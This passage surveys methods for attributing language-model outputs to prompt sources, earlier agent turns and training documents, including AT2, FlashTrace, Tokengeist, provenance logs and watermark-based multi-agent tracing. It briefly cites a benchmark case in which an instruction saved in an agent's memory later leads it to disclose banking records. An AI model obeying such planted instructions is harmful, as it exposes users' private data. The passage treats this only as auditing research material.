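Long responses are harder to attribute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up when a gradient method covers many generated tokens. Running integrated gradients separately for each token can also take more than ten hours for a 5,000-token response, according to Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. Taking the gradient of the whole response's log-probability at once avoids these separate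 runs, but doesn't show which part of the response a source affected.

### Why an attention weight is not an effect

Write $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that an attention head gives to token $j$ when the model processes token $i$. Each head's weights for token $i$ add up to 1. The attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to a source $s$ while the model writes a response of $|R|$ tokens is

$$A_{\ell h}(s)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in s}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

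Attention averaging scores a source by the mean of $A_{\ell h}(s)$ over all heads and layers. In the ContextCite experiments, this worked nearly as well as removal for one model but poorly for another.

One reason attribution from attention weights can fail is that a head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the earlier token, and this vector may be small. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on the first token of the prompt, whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on the departure time, whose vector has length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the departure time one of length 0.4, although the first token has three times the weight. Heads often put large weights on tokens with little meaning, such as the start-of-text marker, since the weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token holds useful information.

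Even a large contribution may not change the answer, because later layers can leave it unused or another head can supply the same information. Tokens also exchange information in every layer, so by the middle of the model, the vector at a period may hold the content of the whole sentence before it. Attention to that period may carry important information or nothing useful, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

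Another problem, according to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), is that attention can reflect words the model does not write. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to text relevant to both, although it writes only one of them. The paper also cites Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that they could often change the attention weights substantially with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), which it also cites, found that a weight did help predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better.

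### AT2

Some attention heads are much more informative than others. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model reads a football report and answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attends mainly to the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others attend to unrelated words. Average attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

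Their method, AT2, learns how much each head should count:

$$\text{AT2}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives the ferry timetable 0.5 and the note about dogs 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The timetable averages 0.30 and the note 0.40, so the note ranks first. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 2.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the timetable scores 1.01 and the note 0.27, so the timetable ranks first.

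AT2 learns its coefficients from removal tests. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid a random half of the tokens, 32 times over, and recorded the probability of the response each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logits of those probabilities. This resembles ContextCite's regression, except that AT2 learns a coefficient for each head instead of each source, and can reuse it on any prompt given to the same model.

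Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response is more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass. On summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently beat both average attention and the gradient norm, and did about as well as removal methods that needed at least 32 runs per response. The tests used the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

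AT2 also did well at attributing a DeepSeek model's final answers to sentences in its reasoning trace. The trace stayed fixed in these tests, so the scores estimate each sentence's direct effect on the answer. Because AT2 adds up separate contributions, it cannot represent two passages that matter only in combination, or two copies of a fact that can replace each other.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, tested AT2 on classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. On 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence, AT2 found that evidence less often than their own method, Jevidence, which uses a similar formula but also uses attention from the positions just before the end of the prompt. Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the time a classifier took to answer. In the Gemma-based models, leave-one-out was 33 to 36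 times slower than Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 removals was 68 to 88 times slower.

Jevidence learned only from leave-one-out scores, but in 20 of 24 models, human annotators marked its top passage as evidence more often than leave-one-out's. The two methods did about equally well when one passage could change the classifier's prediction by itself. Jevidence did better when the evidence was duplicated or when the classifier could answer without the document. In the second case, leave-one-out correctly finds that no passage was necessary, but this counts as a miss when scored against the human labels.

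Jevidence and other attention methods, including AT2, also found the right evidence when the classifier answered wrongly. This helps someone who wants to correct the answer, but it also means that a high attention score can mark a passage as relevant to the question without showing that the passage produced the answer.

### FlashTrace

In the pen trace, the model can take the 8 in its answer directly from "20 − 12 = 8". An attribution method applied only to the answer will therefore credit that step and give almost nothing to the prompt, where the 20, the 4 and the 3 come from. Pan and colleagues describe this as reasoning tokens absorbing the credit. In one example, they had Qwen-3 8B solve a task with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the prompt's share of the credit fell from 19% to 7%. The share of the relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to 9%,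 about what a random ranking would give.

The low score is appropriate if the aim is to measure direct effects. To find the prompt's indirect effects as well, the FlashTrace method first attributes the answer and then the reasoning tokens that received credit.

In each layer, FlashTrace compares the vector $Z$ that a source token contributes to a group of later tokens with the group's total vector $Y$:

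$$\text{proximity}(Z,Y)=\max\big(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1-\lVert Y-Z\rVert_1\big)$$

The score is how much the total would shrink without the contribution, with size measured as the sum of absolute values. If the total is $Y=(3,1)$ and the contribution is $Z=(2,0)$, removing $Z$ reduces the size from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If $Z=(-1,0)$, removing it would make the total larger, so the score is 0. FlashTrace adds up the attention weights for a whole group of tokens before multiplying by the source's vector, so it handles a long passage in one pass instead of token by token.

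It then normalizes the scores to add up to 1 and passes the credit back:

1. Attribute the answer to everything before it. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of credit that goes to reasoning tokens.
2. Treat the reasoning tokens as the new target, each weighted by the credit it received, and attribute them to everything before them.
3. Multiply the prompt's scores from the second pass by $\rho_0$ and add them to its scores from the first.

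More passes, or hops, can follow in the same way. Suppose that in the pen problem, the first pass gives 0.90 to the reasoning, 0.02 to the sentence with the prices and 0.08 to the question. The second pass gives 0.50 to the sentence with the prices, 0.10 to the question and 0.40 to earlier reasoning. In total, the sentence with the prices gets $0.02+0.90\times0.50=0.47$ and the question gets $0.08+0.90\times0.10=0.17$. The remaining 0.36 stays with the earlier reasoning.

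The table shows how many of the relevant prompt tokens each method ranked in the top tenth. IFR (information flow routes) uses the same proximity measure for one output token at a time and doesn't pass credit back. The last column gives the best of four other methods.

| Task | FlashTrace | IFR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 facts in a long text | 48.3% | 47.1% | 39.9% |
| Find 8 facts in a long text | 7.5% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
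| Follow 3 chains of 2 variable assignments | 69.8% | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Follow a chain of 10 variable assignments | 51.4% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA questions | 38.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace's advantage is largest when the model has to follow a chain, and small or absent when the model only has to look up facts. On the task with eight facts, every method did worse than the 10% expected from a random ranking. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to attribute a 5,000-token response, compared with over 38 minutes for IFR, the fastest alternative.

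It is less clear how much the passing back, or recursion, contributes. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that need several steps, Pan and colleagues measured how quickly the response's probability fell as they removed the highest-scoring prompt tokens. FlashTrace scored 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three, where lower is better. On a stricter version of the measure, one hop improved the score only from 0.209 to 0.205. These figures don't support their claim that recursion significantly improves the scores. Recursion more plausibly explains the large gap between FlashTrace and IFR on the variable chains, although they report no test of FlashTrace without recursion there.

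Other studies provide better evidence for passing credit back. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) passed credit back sentence by sentence with five attribution methods. This improved the results in all 40 tests on MorehopQA and a set of factual questions, by 11% on average.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason about images. FlashTrace was usually the best of seven earlier methods at ranking image and text tokens together. The paper's own method, VTRACE, did better by adding up every path through the reasoning instead of following a few hops. In one example, the relevant detail was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, the strongest single path ranked it 51st, and all paths together ranked it 2nd. When VTRACE did not trace indirect paths,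 its average deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273 (lower is better).

All these methods work from a single response. They can estimate how information passed from part of the prompt through a step to the answer, but resampling is needed to determine whether the model would have written an equivalent step without that part of the prompt.

### Internal methods that are also similarity methods

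A score computed from a model's internals may not measure what caused the output. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) describes gradient scores, hidden-state matching and attention weights as similarity metrics between a response and its documents. This description fits hidden-state matching best, because its score is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of a response token and a document token.

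An attention weight, like a hidden-state cosine, starts as a dot product, in this case between a vector computed from the current token and another computed from the earlier token. The model uses this dot product to write the response, whereas an analyst computes the hidden-state cosine afterward, so it has no effect on the output.

Ding and colleagues match each response token to the two document tokens that receive the most attention in a middle layer, then combine the matches. Because the model reads from left to right, these matches can miss context that comes later in the response. In "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", the model writes "one" before "2012", so the attention at "one" may not identify the right year's report. Ding and colleagues therefore use a grammatical parser to find the other words that belong to the same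 fact, and add those words' matches.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on QuoteSum, a set of answers made up largely of quotations. The first column of figures shows how often each method picked the passage people had marked. The second shows how much the log-probability of a phrase fell when the researchers removed the passage the method picked. The third shows the time per phrase.

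| Method | Agreement with people | Fall in log-probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 71.3% | 5.70 | 2,922 ms |
| Hidden-state matching | 80.4% | 5.85 | 85 ms |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 | 23 ms |
| Attention with parsing | 93.3% | 6.17 | 54 ms |
| Random passage | not reported | 0.81 | not reported |
| Best possible passage | not reported | 6.41 | not reported |

Hidden-state matching achieved 91% of the largest possible fall, so a similarity method can be very good at finding passages the model depended on. But copied text is the easiest case for such a method, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test answers written in the model's own words. Parsing mattered more than the choice of internal signal. When they added parsing to a version of hidden-state matching, agreement with people reached 89.4%.

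Hidden states from a different model worked just as well. For answers written by Qwen2, the passages chosen with Llama2's hidden states produced a fall of 5.97, compared with 5.85 for those chosen with Qwen2's own. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because it allows attribution for closed models. But Llama2's hidden states contain no record of how Qwen2 wrote its answer. They match the passage to the answer because the two contain the same text, so an ordinary encoder would also work.

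### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | How close two texts are in an encoder's vector space | The texts | One run of a small encoder per text | Credits unused text on the same topic and misses sources that share no content with the answer |
| Ablation | The change in the answer, or its probability, without a source | The ability to rerun the model, and preferably its token probabilities | One run per source, or about 32 or more per response | Gives little or no credit to a source that has a copy |
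| Gradients | The effect of a tiny change in a source's vectors | The model's weights | One backward pass, or one per step for integrated gradients | Misses sources whose effect is saturated |
| Average attention | How much the model's heads read from a source | The attention weights | Less than one run | Credits tokens that heads read from without changing the answer |
| AT2 | The effect of removal, predicted from attention | The attention weights and a set of removal tests | About 64,000 runs once, then less than one run per response | Misses interactions between sources and may credit relevant but unused text |

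How these methods rank depends on the test. The top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score both measure the effects of removal, and Trinh and colleagues found that they tend to favor methods related to leave-one-out. Human labels favor methods that find relevant text, as the Jevidence results illustrate. Anyone claiming that one method is more accurate should therefore specify whether the test measured dependence or support.

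Which method takes less compute depends on how many answers need tracing. Training AT2 takes as many runs as applying ContextCite to 2,000 responses with 32 removals each. For one disputed answer, removal takes less compute and is more direct. If a service attributes every answer from the same model, AT2 soon takes less compute overall, and an investigator can still use removal to check the answers that matter most. Attention and gradients can also add candidates that a similarity shortlist misses, such as an instruction about tone, which shares no content with the answer it shaped.

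## Tracing an answer back through several turns and tool calls

An assistant that uses tools often bases its answer on something it wrote several turns earlier, which it had based on a tool result or a remark by the user. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give an example from airline customer service. In turn 28 of a conversation, the assistant tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". These are the earlier turns that matter:

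| Turn | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Customer | A user ID, which the assistant uses to look up the booking |
| 9 | Tool | The booking details, including an insurance field |
| 23 | Customer | A health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | Assistant | The conclusion that the customer is eligible, based on turns 9 and 23 |
| 27 | Tool | Confirmation that the booking is cancelled |

Single-pass attribution, which scores all the earlier turns against the claim at once, ranked turn 27 first and missed turns 3 and 23. Turn 27 may explain why the assistant replied when it did, but it contains nothing about insurance, so it can't be used to check the claim.

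Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. The original source gets a low score because the model wrote its answer using a later turn that already contained the information, rather than the source itself. FlashTrace deals with the same problem inside a single response.

### Following the links backward

Tokengeist repeats the attribution at each turn it finds:

1. Score every sentence before the claim, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
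2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a kept turn comes from the user or the system prompt, stop there, because its content came from outside the conversation.
4. If it is a tool result, link it to the assistant turn that made the call, and continue from that turn.
5. If it is an assistant turn, treat the whole turn as the new text to explain, and return to the first step using only the turns before it.

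The search goes back at most eight links and visits each turn once. The program then drops any link that scores below 85% of the highest score among links from the same turn. If three links from a turn score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, the cutoff is 0.085 and the program drops the third. In the airline example, the trace ends at turns 3 and 23, both written by the customer.

Any attribution method, including embedding similarity, can supply the scores, so researchers can compare similarity with other methods while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

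### Similarity against attention and removal

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 passages to trace, taken from 685 conversations in two existing collections. ConFETTI has 109 conversations on subjects such as travel, banking and medical appointments, averaging 17 turns each. TauBench has 576 simulated conversations with airline and retail agents, averaging 27 turns each. Each passage has a reference graph of the turns it came from. The longest chain in a graph averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench.

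Source recall is the share of the original sources that a method finds, however it connects them to the answer. Edge F1 measures whether the links are right. With $P$ for the share of reported links that are in the reference graph and $R$ for the share of reference links that the method reports,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a user gives a date in turn 1, and the assistant repeats it in turn 2 and copies it from there into its answer in turn 3. A method that links turn 3 directly to turn 1 has a source recall of 100% but an edge F1 of 0%, while a method that only links turn 3 to turn 2 has a source recall of 0% and an edge F1 of 67%.

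The table gives results for the passages that Tang and colleagues did not use to choose their settings. The ranges cover two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Similarity uses neither model, so it has a single figure.

| Method | ConFETTI edge F1 | ConFETTI source recall | TauBench edge F1 | TauBench source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, single pass | 26.7 | 58.5% | 10.3 | 39.8% |
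| Similarity, recursive | 37.4 | 80.7% | 14.7 | 76.5% |
| Average attention, single pass | 39.5 | 34.6% | 20.3–20.6 | 16.0–18.6% |
| Average attention, recursive | 72.1–73.0 | 92.6–94.1% | 52.5–55.0 | 88.5–89.1% |
| ContextCite, single pass | 38.3–38.6 | 38.5–41.0% | 16.1–17.9 | 22.9–27.7% |
| ContextCite, recursive | 65.1–67.0 | 83.2–84.5% | 38.1–46.8 | 76.0–78.9% |

In a single pass, similarity finds more of the original sources than attention but gets fewer of the links right. Recursion improves every method, and attention then does better than similarity on both measures. ContextCite, which measures the effect of removing sentences, also gains a lot, so the improvement doesn't depend on attention. On TauBench, ContextCite had a higher edge F1 than attention with two other models that Tang and colleagues tested. AT2, the learned weighting of attention heads, did about as well as average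 attention on ConFETTI but varied more on TauBench, from 40.3 with Llama to 62.8 with Qwen.

Embedding similarity can find distant origins because it doesn't depend on how far apart two passages are in the conversation. A booking number in turn 28 resembles the same number in turn 3 as much as it would if the earlier mention were in turn 27, however often the assistant has repeated it in between. Attention, by contrast, tends to go to the most recent turn that contains what the model needs.

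Embedding similarity is a poor guide to the path information took through a conversation. A customer's original message, the tool result that repeats it and the assistant's summary may all resemble the answer, and their cosine scores don't show the order in which the information passed between them. If the customer's message scores highest, a program that links the answer to the closest match will skip the turns in between. Tool calls are probably hard to trace too, because a function name and an ID number don't look much like the sentence they helped produce.

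A wrong link also sends the rest of the search to the wrong place. If each link had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of four would be entirely right 41% of the time and a chain of seven only 21%. This may be one reason every method has a lower edge F1 on TauBench, where the chains are longer.

Source recall doesn't penalize a method for returning wrong turns, so recursion can raise it partly by returning more turns. A third measure, node F1, does penalize wrong turns, regardless of how the method links them. On TauBench, recursive similarity scored only 26.3 on node F1, compared with 67.8 to 70.6 for recursive attention. Its 76.5% source recall therefore overstates how well it identifies the right turns.

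### Where the improvement comes from

Some of the gain in edge F1 comes from the rule that links each tool result to its call. Averaged over four models, single-pass attention had an edge F1 of 38.4 on ConFETTI. Adding only this rule raised it to 56.7, and the full recursive search raised it to 70.3. The rule is sensible, but the instructions for making the reference graphs required the same link, so the links it adds were bound to be scored as correct. Source recall on TauBench is better evidence that recursion helps, because the rule alone raised it only from 15.4% to 16.2%, while the full search raised it to 86.9%.

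It is less clear how much of the single-pass failure comes from intermediate turns and how much from distance. On ConFETTI, single-pass attention found 65% of the sources that were one link and at most four turns away. It found 30% of those that were equally close but two or three links away, which fits provenance collapse. But it found only 32% of the sources that were one link and at least ten turns away. The results on TauBench were similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that distance matters far less than the number of links, but they base this partly on sources at least four links but at most four turns away, a group they describe as too small to interpret on one of the datasets. The larger groups suggest that both distance and the number of links matter.

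*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also supports recursion, using a different kind of reference. It added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, so the sentences needed for a solution were known in advance. It measured the percentage of needed sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Passing credit back through the model's working raised this percentage in 17 of 20 tests. With a removal method and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 26% to 44%.

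### Running times

On one A100 GPU, recursive similarity took 0.16 seconds per passage. Recursive attention took about 0.6 seconds on ConFETTI, where a single pass took 0.2, and about 1.2 seconds on TauBench. Recursive ContextCite took 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 on TauBench, and its slowest trace took almost 14 minutes. The search could in theory need thousands of attribution calls, but most branches soon reach a user message, and the links from tool results to calls need no scoring.

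Using attention takes so little compute here that speed is not much of a reason to prefer similarity. Lack of access to the original model is not always a reason either. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, and Tang and colleagues traced them by having small open models read the transcripts. Someone with only a transcript can do the same, although this measures the attention of the model reading the transcript, not the one that wrote it.

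To see whether this matters, Tang and colleagues had Llama and Qwen regenerate the assistant turns and then trace their own text. Recursion still helped, raising edge F1 from 52.5 to 83.0 with Llama's attention on ConFETTI. These figures are not comparable with the main results because the test kept only passages whose whole chain the model had reproduced, and those chains were shorter. In a sample of Llama's turns, the attention from rereading the finished text was almost identical to the attention from writing it, if the model had the same instructions in its context both times. An agent that traces its own output this way is using nearly the same attention as when it wrote the text, though attention to a passage does not establish that the passage affected the output.

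### Finding where an error entered

Recursive tracing can be particularly useful when the answer is wrong. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks the assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then asks it to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports the cancellation. That report came from the first request, which the assistant acted on, while the correction shows that the assistant made a mistake. Someone debugging the system needs both turns, but an attribution method should return only the first request.

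On mistaken passages like this one, recursive attention scored 66 out of 100 for finding the turns that led to the error, compared with 16 for a single pass. It scored 28 for finding the turns that would have corrected the error, about the same as a single pass, so a separate search for contradicting evidence is still necessary.

### What the reference graphs record

Language models made the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the passages, then GPT-5.4 and three later GPT models each used the transcript to draw a graph for every passage. A voting procedure picked one graph per passage. Three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and found 95 correct or nearly correct. One researcher decided the 1.1% of cases where no two of the later models agreed closely, plus a few borderline cases.

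The models had instructions to include a turn only if its content was "causally necessary", but nobody removed or changed a turn to test this. The graphs record where a careful reader would say the information came from. Agreement between the models is evidence that they applied the instructions consistently, not that they correctly identified what another model's output depended on internally. People simulated the ConFETTI dialogues, so the main results on that dataset don't describe how any language model produced its answers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with a model's internal causal graph.

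The difference matters most when several turns contain the same information, because an annotator has to pick one of them from the text alone. An investigator could test a link in the insurance example by replacing the health reason in turn 23 with a change of plans and regenerating everything from turn 24. The investigator should simulate the tools, because running them for real might cancel somebody's booking again.

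### One action can have several origins

People may want to know why an agent chose a tool or where it got the values it passed to the tool. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that the answers can lie in different parts of the history, and proposes that the investigator state the question before searching. In the airline case, the customer's request explains why the assistant used the cancellation tool, while an earlier lookup may have supplied the booking number. A ranking that mixes the two questions could put either the request or the lookup first.

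*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead labels one main cause for each of 1,351 agent actions and refusals. The cause can be up to 23 steps before the action, although the average distance is two to four. In one example, an instruction saved in memory later leads the agent to disclose banking records. Language models also did much of the labeling, so this benchmark has the same weakness as the one for Tokengeist.

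One of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, which they take from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), reveals the history to a model one item at a time. The score of item $c_i$ is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the action $y$:

$$s_i=\log p(y\mid c_1,\dots,c_i)-\log p(y\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

The method ranked the labeled cause first for 62% of ordinary task actions but only 34% of unsafe ones. It handles copies differently from leave-one-out. In the ferry prompt, if the timetable comes before the hotel's email, the timetable gets the full 2.89 and the email gets zero, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. But the order can also mislead when two sources work together. The insurance field in turn 9 might do little to raise the probability of a refund claim until the customer gives a health reason in turn 23, and the health reason would then get most of the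 credit for their joint effect.

### Recording provenance during generation

The software running an agent can save some links as they happen, so they don't have to be worked out afterward. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes a system that records prompts, model calls and tool runs in a database, and links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. For the airline conversation, a log like this could show which tool call returned the booking details and what the assistant had in its context when it wrote turn 28.

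It could not establish that the refund claim depended on turn 23. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, says that its recorded links show how calls, tools and events are connected, but not what effect their content had. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends labeling every link as recorded by the software, inferred later by a person or model, or declared by the agent, for example by citing a source. A link meaning that an output would have been different without a source is always inferred, since no log contains the run that didn't happen. The survey also found no evidence that the logging systems it reviewed protect their records against later changes, so anyone relying on a log has to trust whoever keeps it.

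Logs are no help once somebody has copied the text into an email or a report without them. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, address this for text that several agents wrote together. Their method, implicit execution tracing, puts a hidden statistical signal into the words:

1. Give each agent a secret key. As the agent writes, the key and the preceding text determine small changes to the probabilities of the next token.
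2. To check a finished text, score each token against every agent's key. The scores for the agent that wrote it are positive on average, while those for the others average about zero.
3. Average the scores over a window of 64 tokens and look for places where the leading agent changes. These are the boundaries between the agents' contributions.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, 2 to 7 percentage points more than the best adapted version of an older watermarking method. Language models given only the text, with no signal to look for, got at most 32% right.

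The hidden signal also helped find the agent responsible for a failure. In one test, a language model identified that agent 54% of the time from a complete transcript and 4% of the time after the researchers removed the agents' names. Using the signal to restore the names raised accuracy to 24%.

The method requires all the agents to cooperate, and the person checking the text needs their keys. Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about 5%, even when the method had the correct boundaries. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

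The method recovers who wrote each part and in what order, a narrower kind of provenance than Tokengeist targets. If one agent wrote the eligibility decision and another wrote the refund claim, the signal could identify both agents, but it would not show whether the second had relied on the first.

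## Tracing an output to training documents or a teacher model

A model with no documents in its prompt can still answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, because it learned this in training. Deleting text from the prompt can't show which training documents the answer came from. The equivalent test is to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes, which takes a full training run per document. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million web passages, so testing each passage this way was infeasible.

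### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without doing it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training document $z$ on an output $z'$ as

$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

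Here $\theta^*$ denotes the trained model's weights, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a text. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, whereas the gradients used to trace an answer to its prompt are rates of change with the input vectors. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$. Multiplying a document's gradient by the inverse of $H$ estimates how far the weights would shift without that document. Dividing $I$ by the number of training documents gives the expected rise in the loss on $z'$ without the document, so a positive score means the document helped the model produce the output.

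For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is its guess for a number. Its loss is half the squared error, so $H$ is 1, and its 100 training numbers average 5, so training sets the weight to 5. To estimate how much the training number 9 helps the model predict 6, we multiply the gradients for the two numbers, $5-9=-4$ and $5-6=-1$, and divide by 100. The estimated rise in loss from removing 9 is 0.040. Retraining on the other 99 numbers moves the weight to 4.96 and raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.541, an actual rise of 0.041.

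The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have about $6\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. Even the effect it estimates, that of a single document, is uncertain, because two training runs on the same data can differ by more than that effect.

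Many of these methods scale each gradient to length 1, so the score is a cosine similarity. It compares how training on each of two texts would change the model's weights, instead of what the texts mean.

### Word overlap, embeddings and hidden states

BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score. For the Cadillac answer, "Cadillac" and "Detroit" would count for far more than "city". BM25 doesn't require access to the model.

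An external encoder compares the output's meaning with each document's. RepSim (representation similarity) instead takes the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the model under investigation for the output and for each document, often at the last token in the final layer. It assumes that a document influenced an output if the model represents the two similarly. Neither method shows whether a document was in the training data, so an investigator has to establish that separately.

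### Documents that state a fact and documents that change a prediction

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first benchmark for tracing facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on sentences from Wikipedia, then selected facts that it had gotten wrong before this training and right afterward. For each fact, a tracing method had to rank the sentences that stated it above up to 300 others.

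The researchers measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct one always comes second. BM25 scored 0.78, hidden states 0.64 and the gradient method 0.62, even after they had tuned the last two extensively.

Part of the explanation is saturation. If the model had already partly learned a fact in its original training, the new sentences changed it little, so their gradients are small. BM25 also benefits because real sentences about a fact tend to use the same names as the query. A second test removed both problems by using made-up entities whose names varied between sentences ("entity-4" might become "IV-entity"). On that test, the gradient method scored 1.00, hidden states 0.996, and BM25 0.88.

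In the test with real facts, hidden states worked best when taken from the model's first layer, which mostly represents individual words. The researchers concluded that much of the method's success came from matching words, which BM25 does directly and better.

These scores measure corroborative attribution, which is whether a method finds sentences that state the fact. Chang and colleagues also measured whether the retrieved passages affected the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. The table compares BM25, Google's Gecko encoder and their gradient method, TrackStar, on the full set of web passages.

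| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage that states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.64 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11% |

In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar selected raised the probability of a fact by 0.90%, while training on sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%. Documents that state a fact therefore do not always raise its probability the most.

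Some of the passages TrackStar selected suggest how the model may have reached its answer. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who was involved in Ethiopian human rights advocacy. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. When asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, it could have used a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages look like noise, such as the top one for the Cadillac question, which advertised a podcast about comics and an Adam Sandler film.

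The extra training step favors gradient methods, because the product of two gradients approximates the effect of one such step. It also measures how a passage would change the finished model, not how it changed the model during training. If the model had already learned the fact thoroughly from a passage, training on it again might have little effect. The result is good evidence that support and influence differ, but weaker evidence that TrackStar found the passages the answer originally depended on.

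### Where hidden states do well

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on tasks people might use them for, including choosing training data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the documents each method selected as most useful for a given test. The model scored 61.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with RepSim's selection, compared with 58.4% for plain gradient similarity and 59.5% for BM25. A weighted version of RepSim reached 62.4%. These gains are small, given that three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9%. On grade-school mathematics, RepSim did slightly worse than the random average.

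RepSim did much better at finding fewer than 100 unsafe conversations hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On a measure where 1 means every unsafe conversation ranks above every harmless one, it scored 0.989 with the 8-billion-parameter model, while the best gradient method scored 0.627. Its lead was smaller with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and with Pythia-1B it came second to a gradient method.

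The researchers then added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data. RepSim's score fell from 0.989 to 0.585, because refusals are similar in subject and style to unsafe answers. Someone using RepSim to find the documents that made a model unsafe could therefore delete some of the ones meant to make it safe. The scores of gradient methods also fell, but the score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

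For the test on facts, Jiao and colleagues made word matching less of an advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as changing Microsoft to Google. The table shows the share of relevant documents that each method placed in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| RepSim | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
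| Gradient cosine | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |

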